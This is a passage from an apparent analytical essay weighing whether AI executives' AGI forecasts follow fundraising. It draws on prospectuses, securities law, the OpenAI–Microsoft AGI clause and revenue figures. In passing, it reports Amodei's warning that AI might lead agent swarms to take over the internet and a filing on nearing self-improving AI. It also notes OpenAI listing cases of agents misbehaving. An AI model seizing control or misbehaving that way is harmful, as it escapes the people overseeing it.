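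The Korea Times attributes the wider fall to doubts that AI spending, which may exceed $1 trillion this year, will pay off quickly enough. Possible political obstacles to data centers and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership added to the worry. None of these concerns is about when AGI will arrive. A technology can be ready on schedule and still be a bad investment if it costs too much to run or competition drives prices down.

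The share prices don't clearly support the forecast dates either, because investors can buy Anthropic shares without believing in AGI. Suppose a mature company is worth 25 times its annual profit, and its profit is a quarter of its revenue. A value of $1.6 trillion then requires revenue of $256 billion a year, about 3.8 times Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, and at that pace it would reach $256 billion within a year. Growth will surely slow, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might, and investors also want a return while they wait. Even so, they are betting that Anthropic will sell much more software, possibly with people checking its output.

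Revenue is the best financial evidence in the companies' favor. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Anthropic hoped to reach annualized revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 works out to $67 billion a year. OpenAI expected about $36 billion for 2026, according to SmartAsset, and by October it was telling investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion. These figures are evidence against the idea that the companies exaggerate every forecast they give investors. They show strong demand for today's agents, despite their errors, but that demand does not establish when AGI will arrive.

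### Public statements and legal documents

US law is stricter about statements in a prospectus than about remarks on a podcast. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue a company over a materially false or misleading statement in its registration statement (the filing that contains the prospectus) without proving intent to deceive. Investors who sue for fraud over a chief executive's public remarks generally have to prove intent or recklessness, and courts tend to dismiss vague optimism as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

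The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies further protection for forward-looking statements. It generally shields a forecast if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany it, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The Act excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its prospectus. Courts can still dismiss a claim over such a prospectus if specific warnings accompanied the forecast, under the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine. SpaceX and Anthropic have since listed, so their later forecasts can qualify for the 1995 protection.

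Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, a company is not liable under Section 11 merely because an opinion in its registration statement turns out to be wrong. It can be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it misled investors by leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion. A company that gave an AGI date in its registration statement could therefore miss the date without being liable under Section 11, but it could be sued if it had privately disbelieved the date.

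Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Anthropic told investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter says that long lists of risks are normal. Warnings also protect the company if something goes wrong, so their length is poor evidence of what its leaders expect.

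The difference in tone between Anthropic's prospectus and its leaders' public statements is more revealing. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In September he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. In October Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told an International Monetary Fund meeting that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (Newsroom America, 2026). The prospectus, released the same month, is much more restrained, stating that AI "could pose" catastrophic or existential risks. After reading the filing closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded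 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was downplaying the danger and trying to sound as normal as possible.

The legal document's claims about the speed of progress, however, are nearly as bold as those in the speeches. In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added a passage that 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) describes at length. The company told investors that, judging by internal measurements and what it expected of its next models, it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven progress. It said that no existing model had crossed the threshold, and admitted that it had previously been slow to notice a large increase in the pace of its research.

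That passage deserves more weight than Clark's speech, because lawyers checked it and Anthropic is liable for it. But a company is more likely to be sued for leaving out a serious risk than for warning of one that never materializes. Sceptics cited by 凤凰网 add that a prospectus is also promotional, and that claiming to be on the verge of self-improving AI could attract buyers. Mowshowitz reads self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, since the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it.

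OpenAI has been more candid with its investors. For years, it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. OpenAI was warning them that they might lose their whole investment, but the advice also made the company sound as if it might change the world.

### What the word AGI was worth to OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI could have limited Microsoft's rights to its technology by declaring that it had reached AGI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in return for those rights, but they covered only technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist.

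The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under this definition, reliability matters only as far as it affects what customers will pay, so products that often fail could qualify if enough people bought them. Even a brilliant research system would need customers to qualify. At the start of 2025, Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and the company made an operating loss of $20.9 billion that year.

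OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's decision or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%, until the panel confirmed AGI. On annual revenue of $50 billion, that share would be $10 billion.

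A further change in April 2026 removed most of that incentive. OpenAI's payments would now run through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, with a cap on the total. So when Brockman told reporters in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, the claim could not reduce what OpenAI owed under the published terms. Suspicions that he was trying to escape the Microsoft contract rely on the earlier terms. He still had a commercial reason to praise the model, which he was launching that day. According to The Paypers, OpenAI later told investors that its growth had accelerated after the launch.

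### Whether the dates follow the money

Altman's forecasts tend to come around the time of financial deals. OpenAI announced its targets for a research intern and an automated researcher on the day it completed its reorganization in October 2025. In February 2026, just before OpenAI closed its largest funding round, Altman spoke of superintelligence by 2028. In August he promised AGI by the end of the year. Two people told Reuters that by October OpenAI was moving quickly to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing.

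But OpenAI is nearly always raising money. Since late 2024 it has completed or negotiated a large deal about every six months, so about two-thirds of all dates fall within two months of a deal. Three forecasts made at random times would all fall within that window about 30% of the time. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that fundraising determines what Altman says or when he says it.

Amodei's dates fit the theory worse. Anthropic's valuation rose from around $20 billion in 2024 to $965 billion in May 2026 (*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*), while his forecast stayed at roughly 2026 to early 2028. If he were adjusting his forecast to suit investors, we might expect it to have changed at some point during that 48-fold rise. But his date was already close, so keeping it could have helped Anthropic as much as changing it.

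Hassabis is a useful comparison because Alphabet pays for most of its AI work from the profits of its existing business. He moved his date more than the others in 2026, bringing the middle of his range forward by more than four years, although he had no funding round to promote. Alphabet still has to justify its spending to shareholders and compete for researchers, so he isn't free of commercial pressure. But if fundraising alone explained the changes in forecasts, the biggest changes would be at the companies that most need outside money.

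### Insiders, former insiders and academics

People without a stake in an AI company tend to give later dates. The researchers surveyed in 2023 and the experts on the LEAP panel put AGI around the middle of the century or later, some 20 years after the company leaders do. The gap could exist because money biases the leaders, because they know more, having seen models that the public hasn't, or because they mean something easier by AGI.

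Selection could produce the same gap even if everyone were honest. Imagine 100 equally well-informed people whose best guesses for AGI range from 2027 to 2060. Those who expect it before 2032 are the most likely to found an AGI company, join one or persuade investors to back it. The leaders' average date would be earlier than the whole group's, and the public would hear few of the later guesses from inside the industry. This seems to me at least as good an explanation as deliberate hype, and if it is right, checking whether each leader is sincere would not correct the average.

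Former employees offer a partial test of whether financial interest shapes forecasts, since they no longer need to please an employer. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to give up shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than sign away his right to criticize the company. His group now gives some of the earliest dates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public, calling for a ban on self-improving AI. Either man could still gain from a higher share price, because OpenAI later told former employees they could keep their shares and Coxon may own some in Anthropic, but both have spoken out in ways more likely to lower it. Karpathy and Sutskever also left OpenAI and give later dates, so leaving doesn't shift forecasts in one direction.

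The sceptics aren't disinterested either. Sutskever and LeCun run start-ups whose appeal to investors depends on today's methods falling short. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on the limits of neural networks. Kokotajlo's group depends on donors who worry about AI and might worry less if AGI looked 50 years away. Dismissing every forecast made by someone with a financial or professional interest would leave very few of the best-known ones.

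### Statements against commercial interest

In September, while Anthropic was preparing its offering, Amodei published an essay urging companies to improve their most advanced models more slowly. He proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman and Musk agreed. Altman also told Fortune that, with "everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if growth slowed.

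These statements require less sacrifice than they first appear to. Anthropic won't slow down on its own, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. A slowdown that applied to everyone wouldn't weaken its position against its rivals. OpenAI put off its listing but kept raising money privately. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which is a real sacrifice, but each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so each would keep over $4 billion.

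Critics also argue that warnings are a kind of marketing, because saying a product could end civilization implies that it is very powerful. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic published its case for a pause three days after filing for its share offering. Others see an attempt to burden competitors, since large companies can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than small ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Suspicion grew when an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked, because safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already there.

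The theory that warnings about AI are marketing explains some warnings better than others. It doesn't explain why so many employees signed a letter or why researchers resigned, and a company that promises to let in outside evaluators risks having them find something embarrassing. The theory is more plausible for dramatic speeches given in the month of a share offering. A sincere warning that AI will soon be dangerous is also a forecast that AI will soon be powerful, so it is good evidence that the speaker believes in short timelines. It adds almost nothing to the evidence that the speaker is right.

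OpenAI's admissions of failure are more useful because they run against its interest in raising money. Its records of failed research tasks and its list of cases in which agents misbehaved make its products look less capable or less safe. A company interested only in selling AGI would have kept both private.

### How much a motive should count

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2029 and asks an informed person who has nothing to gain from the answer. That person would predict it 80% of the time if AGI were coming by then and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the prediction should raise the investor's estimate to 63%. A chief executive who is raising money might make the same prediction 95% of the time if AGI were coming by then and 80% of the time if it weren't. Hearing it from the chief executive should raise the investor's estimate only from 30% to 34%.

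The financial motive removes nearly all of the statement's value as evidence, but it does not push the estimate below 30%. The fact that executives profit from saying AGI is near is therefore not evidence that it is far away. With the same numbers, the investor's estimate would fall to about 10% if a chief executive declined to make the prediction, so the rare occasions when a company leader moves a predicted date later deserve close attention.

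The discount for fundraising also applies only to what the leaders themselves say. METR's time horizons and Epoch's grades don't change when someone selling shares quotes them, although a company can choose which results to quote and which to withhold, as Anthropic did with its redactions.
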